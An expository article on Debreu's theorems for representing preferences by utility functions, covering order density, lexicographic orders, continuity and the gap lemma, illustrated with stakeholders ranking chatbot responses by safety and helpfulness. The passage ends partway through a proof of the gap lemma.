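# Debreu's theorem on representing preferences by utility functions, and its use in modelling stakeholders

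## What does it mean to represent a preference by a utility function?

Debreu's theorem, a 1954 result by the economist Gérard Debreu, gives conditions under which every option in a set can be assigned a real number so that more preferred options always get higher numbers. Economists call this assignment a utility function, and much of the theory of consumer choice starts from one. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, also use utility functions. They model a stakeholder, meaning a person or group whose preferences a system should take into account, by a utility function over the things the system might do. Doing so assumes something about the stakeholder's preferences, which a simple counting example with four options can show.

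### Preferences, ties and numbers

Suppose a hospital pharmacist reads four possible chatbot responses to a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Response a gives the right answer and the reason for it. Response b gives the right answer without the reason. Response c declines to answer and refers the patient to a pharmacist. Response d gives a wrong answer. The pharmacist ranks a first and d last, and finds b and c equally good.

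Her preference relation, written ≿, holds between x and y when she considers x at least as good as y. She strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≿ y but not y ≿ x. She is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, when both x ≿ y and y ≿ x. In this notation, her ranking of the responses is a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d.

The relation is complete if, for any two options x and y, at least one of x ≿ y and y ≿ x holds. Taking y = x gives x ≿ x. The relation is transitive if x ≿ y and y ≿ z imply x ≿ z. A relation with both properties is called a weak order, where "weak" means that ties may occur.

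A utility function u assigns each option a real number, and it represents the preference if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≿ y. Tied options must therefore receive equal numbers, and a strictly preferred option must receive a larger one. The assignment u(a) = 4, u(b) = u(c) = 3, u(d) = 1 represents the pharmacist's preference. The assignment 4, 3, 2, 1 does not, because it gives c a smaller number than b although the two are tied.

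These definitions don't restrict what a person can care about. In a textbook on game theory, Bonanno (2015) describes a television game in which two players, Sarah and Steven, each choose to split or steal $100,000. If both split, each gets half; if only one steals, that player gets everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. A greedy Sarah ranks taking all the money first and sharing it second, and is indifferent between the two outcomes that leave her with nothing. A fair-minded Sarah may rank the even split first and prefer Steven getting all the money to neither player getting any. Both rankings are weak orders over the same four outcomes, and both have utility functions. A high utility number therefore need not mean a selfish gain, or even a gain in the person's own welfare.

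### What every utility function presupposes

If a function u represents a preference, the preference must be a weak order, meaning that it is complete and transitive. It is complete because any two real numbers can be compared, so for any options x and y, either u(x) ≥ u(y) and x ≿ y, or u(y) ≥ u(x) and y ≿ x. It is transitive because if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z), so x ≿ z. A preference that is not a weak order therefore has no utility function, however many options there are. For example, if someone strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, then u(x) would have to be greater than itself.

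Completeness is easy to accept for four short responses but harder in general. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, Fishburn (1970) defines indifference as the absence of strict preference and points out that this definition covers several states of mind. A person may find x and y equally good, be unsure which he prefers and decline to commit himself, or regard the two as incomparable. Only the first is a tie in the sense of x ~ y above, where the person judges each option to be at least as good as the other.

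The distinction matters because of cases like this one from Fishburn. Someone thinks the best size for an allocation of funds is about $1,000, and likes an amount less the further it is from $1,000. He prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between $1,080 and either of them. If an analyst records both hesitations as ties, transitivity makes $955 and $950 equally good, which contradicts the person's preference for $955. If the analyst records them as missing comparisons instead, the relation is not complete. Either way, no utility function represents the person's preferences. Fishburn quotes a 1950 work by Armstrong that attributes such cases to "the imperfect powers of discrimination of the human mind". If that is right, they should be common wherever options differ by small steps.

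### Finitely many options

For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are also sufficient. Let u(x) be the number of options y, counting x itself, such that x ≿ y. For the pharmacist, a is at least as good as all four responses, so u(a) = 4. Responses b and c are each at least as good as b, c and d, so u(b) = u(c) = 3. Response d is at least as good only as itself, so u(d) = 1.

To see that the count always works, suppose first that x ≿ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as. The count for x therefore includes every option in the count for y, so u(x) ≥ u(y). Now suppose that x ≿ y fails. Completeness gives y ≿ x, so by the same reasoning the count for y includes every option in the count for x. It also includes y itself, which the count for x leaves out, so u(y) > u(x). Hence u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≿ y, and u represents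 the preference.

### A countable list of options

Counting can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose the options are waiting times of 1, 2, 3, ... days, and a patient always prefers the shorter wait. Each wait is at least as good as infinitely many others, so every option would get the same infinite count.

The remedy is to give the options weights that add up to a finite total. A set is countable if a list x₁, x₂, x₃, ... can contain all of its members. Given such a list, in any order, let

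u(x) = the sum of 2^(−n) over all n with x ≿ xₙ.

The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... add up to 1, so every u(x) is a definite number no greater than 1. The proof follows the finite one. If x ≿ y, then every weight in the sum for y also appears in the sum for x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≿ y fails, then y ≿ x, and the sum for y includes every weight in the sum for x. Since y is on the list, say at place m, the weight 2^(−m) appears in the sum for y but not in the sum for x. So u(y) exceeds u(x) by at least 2^(−m).

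If the patient's waits are listed from shortest to longest, a wait of n days has utility 2^(−n) + 2^(−n−1) + ... = 2^(1−n). One day has utility 1, two days 1/2, three days 1/4, and so on, without ever reaching 0. The list does not have to follow the ranking. The method also works for someone who ranks all fractions by size, even though no list can run through them from best to worst, because another fraction lies between any two.

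The same formula applies to the pharmacist's four responses, where it is easy to check by hand. The table shows the plain count next to the weighted sums for two orders of listing.

| Response | Count | Sum, listed a, b, c, d | Sum, listed d, c, b, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 15/16 | 15/16 |
| b | 3 | 7/16 | 14/16 |
| c | 3 | 7/16 | 14/16 |
| d | 1 | 1/16 | 8/16 |

In all three columns, a ranks first, b and c tie for second, and d ranks last. The distances between the numbers differ, but they reflect only the order in which someone happened to write down the responses.

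Fishburn proves the countable case differently, using a method he likens to earlier proofs by Birkhoff (1948) and by Suppes and Zinnes (1963). He groups tied options into classes, then assigns each class a number in turn. The first class gets 0. The mth class gets m if it ranks above all the earlier ones and −m if it ranks below them all. Otherwise, it falls between two earlier classes that have no other earlier class between them, and it gets the first fraction, from some fixed list of all fractions, that lies strictly between their two numbers. Such a fraction always exists because there is one between any two different numbers. For the pharmacist, if we take a first, then d, then the tied pair, a gets 0, d gets −2 and the tied pair gets a fraction between −2 and 0.

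His proof works with classes, so only the classes have to be countable. A doctor might sort every possible dose of a drug, measured on a continuous scale, into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and draw no finer distinction. The doses are uncountable, but they fall into just two classes, so a utility of 1 for acceptable doses and 0 for unacceptable ones represents her preference.

### How far the preference fixes the numbers

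The table shows three utility functions for one preference, and there are infinitely many more. Let f be a strictly increasing function, meaning that s > t implies f(s) > f(t). If u represents a preference, then so does v(x) = f(u(x)), because f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) does. Squaring the pharmacist's counts gives 16, 9, 9 and 1. Another choice of f could give 1,000, 3, 3 and −50. Both sets of numbers represent her ranking as well as the counts do.

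The utility function representing a preference is unique up to a strictly increasing transformation. Suppose u and v both represent the same preference. For each value t that u takes, choose an option x with u(x) = t and define f(t) = v(x). The choice of x does not matter, because two options with the same u-value are tied and so have the same v-value. An option with a larger u-value is strictly preferred, so it also has a larger v-value. Therefore f is strictly increasing on the values that u takes, and v(x) = f(u(x)) for every option x.

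Economists call this kind of utility ordinal. If a scores 4 and b scores 3, this means only that the pharmacist prefers a to b; the one-point difference does not correspond to anything in her judgement. Cardinal utility, in which differences between the numbers also carry meaning, requires information that a ranking does not contain.

### From Pareto to Debreu

Vilfredo Pareto brought the ordinal view into economics in 1906. On this view, we can meaningfully ask which of two options a person prefers, but not by how much. If the ranking is basic and utility numbers only record it, an economist who uses a utility function needs to prove that one exists for that ranking.

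In 1943 the statistician Herman Wold showed how to construct a utility function for bundles of goods. He assumed that more is better and that the preference has no jumps, meaning that a small enough change in two bundles never reverses a strict preference between them. The utility of a bundle x is the amount t for which x is exactly as good as a bundle containing t of every good. Such a t exists because a bundle with none of any good is no better than x, a bundle with enough of every good is at least as good as x, and the preference has no jumps in between. There is only one such t because more is better. For example, a person who judges two goods by the product of their amounts is indifferent between a bundle of 2 and 8 units and a bundle of 4 and 4, so the first bundle has utility 4. The construction depends on the options being amounts of goods, so it doesn't help with options that have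 no scale like t.

Samuel Eilenberg had studied the question as pure mathematics two years earlier, in a paper on ordered topological spaces. A topological space is a set with a notion of which points are near each other, and it is connected if it does not split into separate pieces. *Existence of an order-preserving function on normally preordered spaces* states his result in modern terms: if the space is connected and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, then every weak order without jumps has a utility function without jumps.

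Eilenberg, however, considered only rankings without ties, which is a severe restriction, as Khan and Uyanık (2020) explain in *Continuity, Additivity and Monotonicity Postulates*. He also proved that a connected space with at least two points has a complete, transitive, tie-free ranking without jumps only if the set of ordered pairs of different points is disconnected. For a line, this set is disconnected because two points cannot change places without meeting, so the pairs with the smaller number first are separated from those with the larger number first. In a plane, two points can change places by moving around each other, so the set is connected and no such ranking exists. A person who compares options along two continuous dimensions, such as cost and quality, must therefore rank some options as tied if her preference is complete, transitive and free of jumps.

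Debreu (1954), in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*, took up Eilenberg's question but allowed ties. Khan and Uyanık cite a remark by the economist Tjalling Koopmans that Debreu credited Eilenberg's paper with the mathematical essence of one of his propositions. In his *Review of Thrall, Coombs, Davis, eds., Decision Processes*, the volume containing Debreu's chapter, Patrick Suppes discussed, alongside Debreu's sufficient conditions, a ranking that no numerical function represents. This ranking is the lexicographic order of the plane, which compares points by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. The order is complete and transitive, which would guarantee a numerical representation if the set were finite or countable.

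Comparability and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function when there are uncountably many options. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found finance textbooks confused about this. He notes that Fama and Miller asserted that the two conditions suffice when the options are lists of n real numbers, and replies that the claim fails even for a single good, where each option is one number. The constructions for countable sets start from a list of the options or of their indifference classes, and an uncountable set may have no such list. Positive weights cannot replace the list, because uncountably many of them never add up to a finite total. Having uncountably many classes does not always rule out a utility function, however. The ranking of all real numbers by size has uncountably many, and the number itself serves as the utility. This ranking differs from the lexicographic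 order in having a countable order-dense set, a selection of options spread closely enough through the ranking to replace the missing list.

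## Which rankings of infinitely many options have a utility function?

A weak order has a utility function if and only if it has a countable order-dense set. A set Q of options is order-dense if, whenever x ≻ y, some q in Q satisfies x ≿ q ≿ y. This q may tie with x or y, or be one of them. The condition depends only on the ranking, so it applies to doses, documents or plans without any notion of which options are close to each other.

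With countably many options, Q can contain all of them, because q = x always works. For the doctor who sorts doses into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", Q needs only one acceptable dose, because whenever the doctor strictly prefers one dose to another, the preferred dose is acceptable and so ties with the one in Q. For the real numbers ranked by size, Q can be the set of rational numbers (all positive and negative fractions and zero), because there is a rational number between any two different real numbers.

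### From an order-dense set to a utility function

Suppose q₁, q₂, q₃, ... is a list of the members of a countable order-dense set. For every option x, whether or not it is on the list, let

u(x) = (sum of 2^(−n) over all n with x ≿ qₙ) − (sum of 2^(−n) over all n with qₙ ≿ x).

Each qₙ adds 2^(−n) to the utility of x if x is strictly better than qₙ, and subtracts 2^(−n) if x is strictly worse. If x and qₙ tie, 2^(−n) appears in both sums and cancels.

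To see that u represents the preference, suppose that x ~ y. Then x and y compare the same way with every benchmark, so u(x) = u(y). Suppose instead that x ≻ y. By transitivity, x does at least as well as y against every benchmark, so no benchmark contributes less to u(x) than to u(y). Because the set is order-dense, some benchmark qₘ satisfies x ≿ qₘ ≿ y. It contributes 0 or 2^(−m) to u(x), and 0 or −2^(−m) to u(y). These cannot both be 0, because x and y would then both tie with qₘ and therefore with each other. So u(x) exceeds u(y) by at least 2^(−m).

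In the pharmacist's ranking a ≻ b ~ c ≻ d, the set containing only response b is order-dense. The formula gives a utility of 1/2 to a, 0 to b and c, and −1/2 to d. The single sum that worked for countable sets, where every option was on the list, would give 1/2 to a, b and c, and so lose her preference for a over b.

The formula can produce a function with large jumps even for a simple ranking. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, ranked by size, and the list of rationals begins with 1/2, then 0.501 gets a utility at least 1 higher than 0.499, although all the utilities lie between −1 and 1. Using each number as its own utility represents the same ranking without jumps. Whether a ranking has a utility function without such jumps is a separate question, which requires a notion of nearness between options.

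Fishburn proves this half of the theorem differently, following outlines by Birkhoff (1948) and by Luce and Suppes (1965). He first assigns numbers to a countable set of indifference classes, then gives every other class the midpoint between the numbers below it and the numbers above it. Without a further step, this can wrongly make two classes tie. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, followed by a better option b and a still better option a, and the countable set consists of the rationals and a. If each rational keeps its own value and a gets 1, the numbers below b come arbitrarily close to 1 and the only number above it is 1, so b also gets 1. Fishburn avoids this by adding classes like b to the countable set before he assigns numbers. The enlarged set is still countable because each member of the original set can be next above at most one such class and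 next below at most one.

### From a utility function to an order-dense set

Conversely, suppose that a function u represents the preference. We can build a countable order-dense set Q in two steps.

There are only countably many pairs of rational numbers r < s. For each pair, if some option has a utility strictly between r and s, put one such option in Q. Now suppose x ≻ y and some option z has a utility strictly between u(y) and u(x). Then there are rationals r and s with u(y) < r < u(z) < s < u(x), so the option chosen for r and s ranks strictly between x and y.

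In the remaining case, no option has a utility between u(y) and u(x), so the interval from u(y) to u(x) is a jump in the range of u. The first step can miss an option that is needed here. For example, if the utilities fill the stretches from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, there is a jump from 1 to 2, and Q may contain no option with utility 1 or 2. The second step therefore adds to Q, for every jump, one option whose utility is the upper end of the jump. For the jump from u(y) to u(x), the added option q ties with x, so x ≿ q ≿ y.

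The second step adds only countably many options. Two different jumps cannot overlap. If they did, an end of one would lie inside the other, but each end is the utility of some option, and no option has a utility inside a jump. Each jump therefore contains a rational number that no other jump contains. There are only countably many rationals, so there are only countably many jumps.

### Two wordings and several authors

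Some authors define order density with strict preferences. In the main statement of his theorem, Fishburn requires that whenever x ≻ y and neither is in Q, some q in Q satisfies x ≻ q ≻ y. In the summary of the same chapter, he requires only x ≿ q ≿ y, but for every pair with x ≻ y, including pairs with members in Q.

The two wordings are equivalent if the strict one refers to indifference classes, as it does in Fishburn's theorem. Suppose Q meets the weak condition, and take x ≻ y from two classes that contain no member of Q. The weak condition gives a q in Q with x ≿ q ≿ y, and both preferences are strict because q ties with neither x nor y. Conversely, suppose a set of classes meets the strict condition, and form Q by picking one option from each class. For any x ≻ y, if the class of x or of y is in the set, the option picked from it satisfies the weak condition. Otherwise, the strict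 condition gives a member of Q strictly between x and y.

The strict wording is too demanding if it refers to individual options and ties are possible. Belavkin (2014) states it this way in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, for all pairs of options outside the countable set. But if the acceptable and the unacceptable doses each cover a continuous range, any countable set leaves out some doses of both kinds, and no dose ranks strictly between an acceptable and an unacceptable one. The doctor's preference would then fail the condition even though it has a utility function. Belavkin's statement is correct for rankings without ties.

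Authors also differ on whom to credit. Belavkin names only Debreu, while Fishburn cites both Birkhoff and a lemma in Debreu's 1954 paper. Mathematicians also link the theorem with Arthur Milgram, whose *Partially ordered sets, separating systems and inductiveness* appeared in 1939. A later paper is titled *The continuous analogue and generalization of the classical Birkhoff-Milgram theorem*.

The main idea goes back to Georg Cantor, who characterised the order of the real line in 1895. He considered rankings that have no ties, no best or worst member, and a countable subset with a member strictly between any two options in the ranking. Such a ranking has the same order as the real numbers if every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, notes that the modern proof of the order-density theorem relies on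 a theorem of Cantor's about ordered sets.

### A stakeholder who puts safety first

Suppose a hospital's safety officer gives each possible chatbot response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, which can each be any real number from 0 to 1. The officer prefers the safer response, however small the difference, and considers helpfulness only when two responses are equally safe. So (s, h) ≻ (t, k) if s > t, or if s = t and h > k. This ranking is the lexicographic order on the unit square, and it has no utility function.

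Suppose the officer's ranking had a utility function u. At each safety level s, the officer prefers the fully helpful response (s, 1) to the useless response (s, 0), so the numbers from u(s, 0) to u(s, 1) form an interval of positive length. If s > t, the officer prefers even the useless response at level s to the fully helpful one at level t. Hence u(s, 0) > u(t, 1), and the whole interval for s lies above the interval for t. Each interval contains a rational number, and no two intervals share one. Every real number from 0 to 1 would therefore have its own rational number.

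There are too few rationals for this. We can list all the rationals, for instance by ordering fractions by the sum of their numerator and denominator. But no list contains every real number from 0 to 1. Given any list, we can write down a decimal whose nth digit is 2 if the nth number on the list has 1 as its nth digit, and 1 otherwise. The new number differs from every number on the list. Using only the digits 1 and 2 avoids problems with numbers that have two decimal forms, such as 0.5, which is also 0.4999... This argument also goes back to Cantor, and Fishburn sets a version of it as an exercise.

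The order-density theorem gives the same result more quickly. Any q with (s, 1) ≿ q ≿ (s, 0) must have safety score s. An order-dense set must therefore contain a response at every safety level, and since there are uncountably many levels, the set can't be countable.

Both arguments use only two helpfulness scores, 0 and 1. The officer's ranking would therefore have no utility function even if the officer judged helpfulness only by whether a response answers the question, as long as safety varied continuously and always came first.

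No formula that gives each response a single real number can get all of the officer's comparisons right. For example, the weighted sum 1,000s + h ranks two responses correctly whenever their safety scores differ by more than 0.001, but it can fail when the difference is smaller. A response with safety 0.5005 and helpfulness 0 gets 500.5, while one with safety 0.5 and helpfulness 1 gets 501, so the less safe response ranks higher. A larger weight limits such errors to smaller differences in safety but never removes them. One can still apply the officer's ranking by keeping the two scores separate and comparing safety first, then helpfulness.

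Fishburn also gives an example of the failure that Varma pointed out for single numbers. The options are the numbers from −1 to 1. The number further from zero is better, and if two are equally far, the positive one is better. So 0.3 is better than −0.3, and nothing ranks between them. The same is true of every other such pair, so an order-dense set would have to contain at least one number from each of uncountably many pairs. A utility function for this ranking would have uncountably many jumps, which is impossible.

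### A test that is easier to apply

Fishburn acknowledges that the order-density condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation. For options that consist of several amounts or scores, he proves that three other conditions are together sufficient for a utility function to exist. The first is that the preference is a weak order. The second is that an option gets better whenever at least one of its scores rises and none falls. The third is that if x ≺ y ≺ z, then some weighted average of x and z, with positive weight on each, is worse than y, and another is better.

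The safety officer's preference meets the first two conditions but not the third. Let x have safety 0.5 and helpfulness 0, let y have safety 0.5 and helpfulness 1, and let z have safety 0.6 and helpfulness 0. Then x ≺ y ≺ z. Every mix of x and z has safety above 0.5, so the officer prefers it to y. This holds however close the mix is to x, even though y has the highest possible helpfulness.

Fishburn shows that when all three conditions hold on the unit square, any response ranked strictly between (0, 0) and (1, 1) ties with exactly one mix of the two. These mixes are the points (t, t), so t can serve as the utility of every response that ties with (t, t), much as in Wold's construction for bundles of goods. The officer's ranking has no ties, so a response such as (0.5, 1) does not tie with any point on the diagonal. For sets of options with no worst and best corner to mix, Fishburn uses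 mixes with rational weights and rational scores to build a countable order-dense set, then applies the general theorem.

### Countably many levels of safety

If safety can take only finitely or countably many values, the officer's ranking has a utility function, even if helpfulness varies continuously. Let Q be the set of responses (s, h) where s is a possible safety level and h is a rational number from 0 to 1. Q is countable because all pairs formed from two countable lists can be put in a single list.

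To check that Q is order-dense, take (s, h) ≻ (t, k). If s = t, then h > k, and there is a rational r between k and h, so (s, r) ranks between the two responses. If s > t, then (s, 0) is no better than (s, h), and it is better than (t, k) because it is safer. This second case works because Q contains (s, 0) for every possible safety level s. A countable set cannot contain all of these responses when there are uncountably many safety levels.

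A utility function is easy to write down when there are only a few levels. Suppose the officer classes responses as unsafe, borderline or safe, and numbers these levels 0, 1 and 2. Then u = level + h/2 represents the preference. Unsafe responses get utilities from 0 to 0.5, borderline ones from 1 to 1.5, and safe ones from 2 to 2.5. Without the division by 2, a useless borderline response would tie with a fully helpful unsafe one.

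A similar formula works for any countable set of levels s₁, s₂, s₃, ..., listed in any order. For a response with safety sₘ and helpfulness h, let

u(sₘ, h) = (sum of 2^(−n) over all n with sₙ < sₘ) + h × 2^(−m−1).

If two responses are equally safe, the more helpful one gets the larger number. If sₘ > sⱼ, the sum for sₘ includes every term in the sum for sⱼ, plus 2^(−j). Helpfulness adds at most half of 2^(−j) to the utility of a response at level sⱼ, which is too little to make up the difference. The formula works even if the safety levels are all the rationals from 0 to 1, where no level comes immediately after another.

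Each safety level thus has its own interval of utilities, and the real line can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals. A utility function therefore exists if safety has countably many levels, even when helpfulness varies continuously, but not if safety varies continuously, even when helpfulness has only two levels.

In practice, people record scores to a fixed number of decimal places. With two decimals, there are 101 safety levels, and 200s + h represents the officer's ranking of the recorded scores. With three decimals, a weight of 200 is too small, but 2,000 works. However, rounding can change which response is preferred. True safety scores of 0.804 and 0.801 both round to 0.80, so helpfulness decides between the two responses, and the function may rank the less safe one first, which the officer would reject.

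Other stakeholders may require only that safety reach a pass mark. Suppose a ward manager accepts any response with a safety score of at least 0.9, prefers every acceptable response to every unacceptable one, and otherwise compares only helpfulness. This ranking has only two levels of safety, although the scores are continuous. A utility of h + 2 for acceptable responses and h for unacceptable ones represents the manager's preference exactly, without rounding the scores.

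## What did Debreu prove about continuous utility functions?

The ward manager's utility function jumps at the pass mark. A fully helpful response gets a utility of 3 if its safety score is 0.9, but 1 if its score is 0.8999. Every utility function for this manager jumps there, because the ranking changes abruptly. Even a ranking that changes gradually can have utility functions that jump, as the sum over a list of benchmarks did for the numbers from 0 to 1. In 1954 Debreu used topology to describe two kinds of option sets on which every gradually changing ranking has a utility function that also changes gradually.

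### Open sets and continuous preferences

A topology on a set of options specifies which of its subsets count as open. Roughly, a set is open if, for each option it contains, it also contains every option close enough to that one. A set is closed if the options outside it form an open set, so a closed set contains every option that it comes arbitrarily close to. If responses are scored for safety and helpfulness, those with safety above 0.9 form an open set, and those with safety of at least 0.9 form a closed one.

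A space is connected if it does not split into two non-empty open sets that have no option in common. It is separable if some countable set of options has a member in every non-empty open set. It is second countable if there is a countable list of open sets such that every open set is a union of sets on the list. Debreu called this "perfectly separable". The unit square has all three properties. The points with rational coordinates make it separable, and the discs with rational centres and radii make it second countable.

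A function u is continuous if, for every number t, the options with u(x) > t and the options with u(x) < t each form an open set. A preference is continuous if, for every x, the options at least as good as x and the options at most as good as x each form a closed set. In a weak order, the options outside the first set are exactly those strictly worse than x, and the options outside the second are exactly those strictly better, so a weak order is continuous exactly when these strictly worse and strictly better options each form an open set for every x.

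A preference with a continuous utility function must be continuous, because the options strictly better than x are those with utility above u(x). The safety officer's preference on the unit square is not continuous, so it has no such utility function. The responses (0.51, 0), (0.501, 0), (0.5001, 0), ... are all better than (0.5, 1), because they are safer. But they approach (0.5, 0), which is worse than (0.5, 1).

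### The two theorems of 1954

Debreu's theorems go in the other direction, from a continuous preference to a continuous utility function. Let ≿ be a continuous weak order on a topological space X.

- Connected-space theorem: if X is connected and separable, ≿ has a continuous utility function.
- Second-countable theorem: if X is second countable, ≿ has a continuous utility function.

The connected-space theorem extends Eilenberg's result to allow ties, by grouping tied options into classes and ranking the classes. Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, consider this extension straightforward and think Debreu's real contribution was the second-countable theorem and the lemma behind it. They also report that the mathematician Paul Halmos prompted Debreu to go back to Eilenberg's work, and that Debreu found Wold's restriction to bundles of goods unnecessary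 because a more general treatment "involves no additional mathematical cost".

Each theorem covers spaces that the other does not. If a drug comes in doses of 1 to 2 mg and of 5 to 6 mg, the set of doses is second countable but not connected. More generally, any set of lists of n real numbers is second countable, so the second-countable theorem applies whenever finitely many scores describe each option. The connected-space theorem covers some spaces that are not second countable. One example is the set of all policies that assign a number from 0 to 1 to every possible temperature, where two policies count as close if they nearly agree at some chosen finite set of temperatures.

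### From the topology to an order-dense set

Both proofs first find a countable order-dense set, then use the order-density theorem to obtain a utility function, and finally remove any jumps in that function. They differ only in how they find the order-dense set.

Suppose that X is connected and separable, and let D be a countable set with a member in every non-empty open set. Take any x ≻ y. The options better than y form an open set that contains x, and the options worse than x form an open set that contains y. Every option z belongs to at least one of these sets, because if z is not better than y, then x ≻ y ≿ z. Since X is connected, the two sets overlap. The overlap is open, so it contains a member of D, which ranks strictly between x and y. Hence D is order-dense.

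In a second countable space there may be pairs x ≻ y with no option ranked strictly between them, so this argument is not enough. Let B₁, B₂, B₃, ... be the countable list of open sets. Let Q contain one option from each non-empty Bₙ, plus one best member of each Bₙ that has any. If x ≻ y and some option ranks strictly between them, the options between them form a non-empty open set. That set contains some non-empty Bₙ, and therefore a member of Q.

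If nothing ranks between x and y, the set of options worse than x is open and contains y, so some Bₙ contains y and consists entirely of options worse than x. No member of Bₙ is better than y, since it would then rank between x and y. So y is a best member of Bₙ, and Q contains an option that ties with y. In both cases some q in Q satisfies x ≿ q ≿ y.

For example, let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, with larger numbers better. No option ranks between 1 and 2. The options greater than 0.9 and less than 1.1 form an open set whose best member is 1, so the construction puts 1 in Q.

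### Which jumps do harm

The order-density theorem now gives a utility function, but that function may have jumps that the preference lacks. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 2, ranked by size, and let u(x) = x for x below 1 and u(x) = x + 1 from 1 on. This function represents the ranking but is not continuous, because the set of options with utility above 1.5 runs from 1 to 2, including 1 but none of the numbers just below it.

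The utilities in this example run from 0 up to but not including 1, and then from 2 to 3. If we subtract 1 from every utility of 2 or more, we close the gap and get x itself, which is a continuous utility function.

Ouwehand (2010), in *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma*, quotes the terms Debreu introduced for such cases in 1964. A gap in a set S of numbers is an interval of positive length that contains no member of S, has members of S on both sides, and is as long as possible. A gap is open if it contains neither endpoint, which means both endpoints belong to S. In the example, the gap contains 1 but not 2, so it is half-open. If the options are instead the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and each number is its own utility, the gap from 1 to 2 is open. The utility function is still continuous, because the options themselves have the same gap.

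If a function u represents a continuous preference and all the gaps in its values are open, u is continuous. To check this, take any number t and consider the options with utility above t.

- If t is the utility of some option z, they are the options strictly better than z, which form an open set because the preference is continuous.
- If t lies in a gap from u(y) to u(z), they are the options strictly better than y.
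- If t lies above or below all the utilities, they are none of the options or all of them, and both of these sets are open.
- Otherwise, there are utilities above t that come arbitrarily close to it. The options with utility above t are then those that are strictly better than some z with u(z) > t. They form a union of open sets, which is open.

The argument for options with utility below t is the same with the order reversed. The argument fails for the half-open gap in the example because no option has a utility of 1, so there is no y to compare with. Estevan (2020), in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, therefore calls half-open gaps "bad" gaps. A gap that contains both of its endpoints does not prevent continuity.

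### Why sliding the pieces together can fail

We can always close finitely many bad gaps by lowering each utility by the total length of the bad gaps below it. But when there are infinitely many, this procedure can assign the same utility to alternatives that were ranked differently.

We can use the Cantor set to build a set in which every gap is bad. We start with the numbers from 0 to 1 and remove the open middle third, from 1/3 to 2/3. We then remove the open middle third of each remaining piece, and repeat this step forever. The numbers that are never removed form the Cantor set. Taking away the left endpoint of every removed interval as well, such as 1/3, 1/9 and 7/9, leaves a set S. Every gap in S is bad because it contains its left endpoint but not its right one.

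There is one gap of length 1/3, two of length 1/9, four of length 1/27, and so on. Their lengths add up to 1, the length of the whole interval. Likewise, the gaps below any member s of S have a total length of s. Sliding therefore moves every s to s − s = 0, so all the options tie.

The set S can arise from an ordinary ranking, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 ranked by size. We can define a utility function u for this ranking as follows. For each x below 1, we write x in binary, using a finite expansion if there is one, replace every digit 1 with a 2, and read the result in base 3 to get u(x). For example, 1/2 is 0.1 in binary, which becomes 0.2 in base 3, so u(1/2) = 2/3. If we also set u(1) = 1, the values of u are exactly the members of S.

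The Cantor function removes the gaps in S. It takes a member of the Cantor set, written in base 3 with only the digits 0 and 2, replaces every 2 with a 1, and reads the result in binary. Two different members of the Cantor set get the same value only if they are the endpoints of the same removed interval. S contains no left endpoints of removed intervals, so no two members of S get the same value. The values on S cover every number from 0 to 1, so no gaps remain.

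| Option x | Utility u(x) | Total length of gaps below u(x) | After sliding | After the Cantor function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Estevan calls a set of utilities like S a "discontinuous Cantor set". Such a set can arise unintentionally, because the formula used to prove the order-density theorem produces one when applied to the numbers from 0 to 1, ranked by size, with a list q₁, q₂, q₃, ... of the rationals as benchmarks. At each qₙ strictly between 0 and 1, the utility rises by 2^(−n) on reaching qₙ and by another 2^(−n) immediately after it. Together with one jump at 0 and one at 1, these jumps account for the entire rise from u(0) to u(1), so sliding would make every option tie here too.

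### The gap lemma

Debreu proved in his gap lemma that for every set S of real numbers, there is a strictly increasing function g on S such that all the gaps in the values of g are open. If u represents a continuous preference and S is the set of values of u, then g(u(x)) represents the same preference and is continuous, even if u is not.

The lemma took ten years to reach its final form. The review of *Representations of preference orderings* (1995), a monograph by Bridges and Mehta, dates it to Debreu's 1954 chapter. According to Ouwehand, Debreu noted an error in his original proof in 1964 and corrected it by proving the lemma. Ouwehand does not describe the faulty step. Both theorems of 1954 are true as stated despite the error. Debreu's corrected argument is four pages long, and textbooks such as Fishburn's omit it.

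Ouwehand gives a shorter proof, which starts from a countable subset Z of S. For each interval with rational endpoints that contains a member of S, Z includes one such member. It also includes the smallest member of S, if there is one, and both members of every pair a < b in S with no member of S between them. There are only countably many such pairs, for the same reason that the range of a utility function has only countably many jumps. The main text of his proof includes only the lower member of each pair, although his closing remarks assume both. Both are needed, because if S consists of the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and Z omits 2, the construction gives 1 and 2 the same value.

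Next, we list the members of Z and, going down the list, give each a number f(z) between 0 and 1. The first gets 1/2. A later one larger than all earlier ones gets the midpoint between the highest number so far and 1. One smaller than all earlier ones gets half the lowest number so far. Any other gets the midpoint between the numbers of its two nearest neighbours among the earlier ones. This rule compares members of Z only by which is larger, so the lengths of the gaps in S don't affect f.

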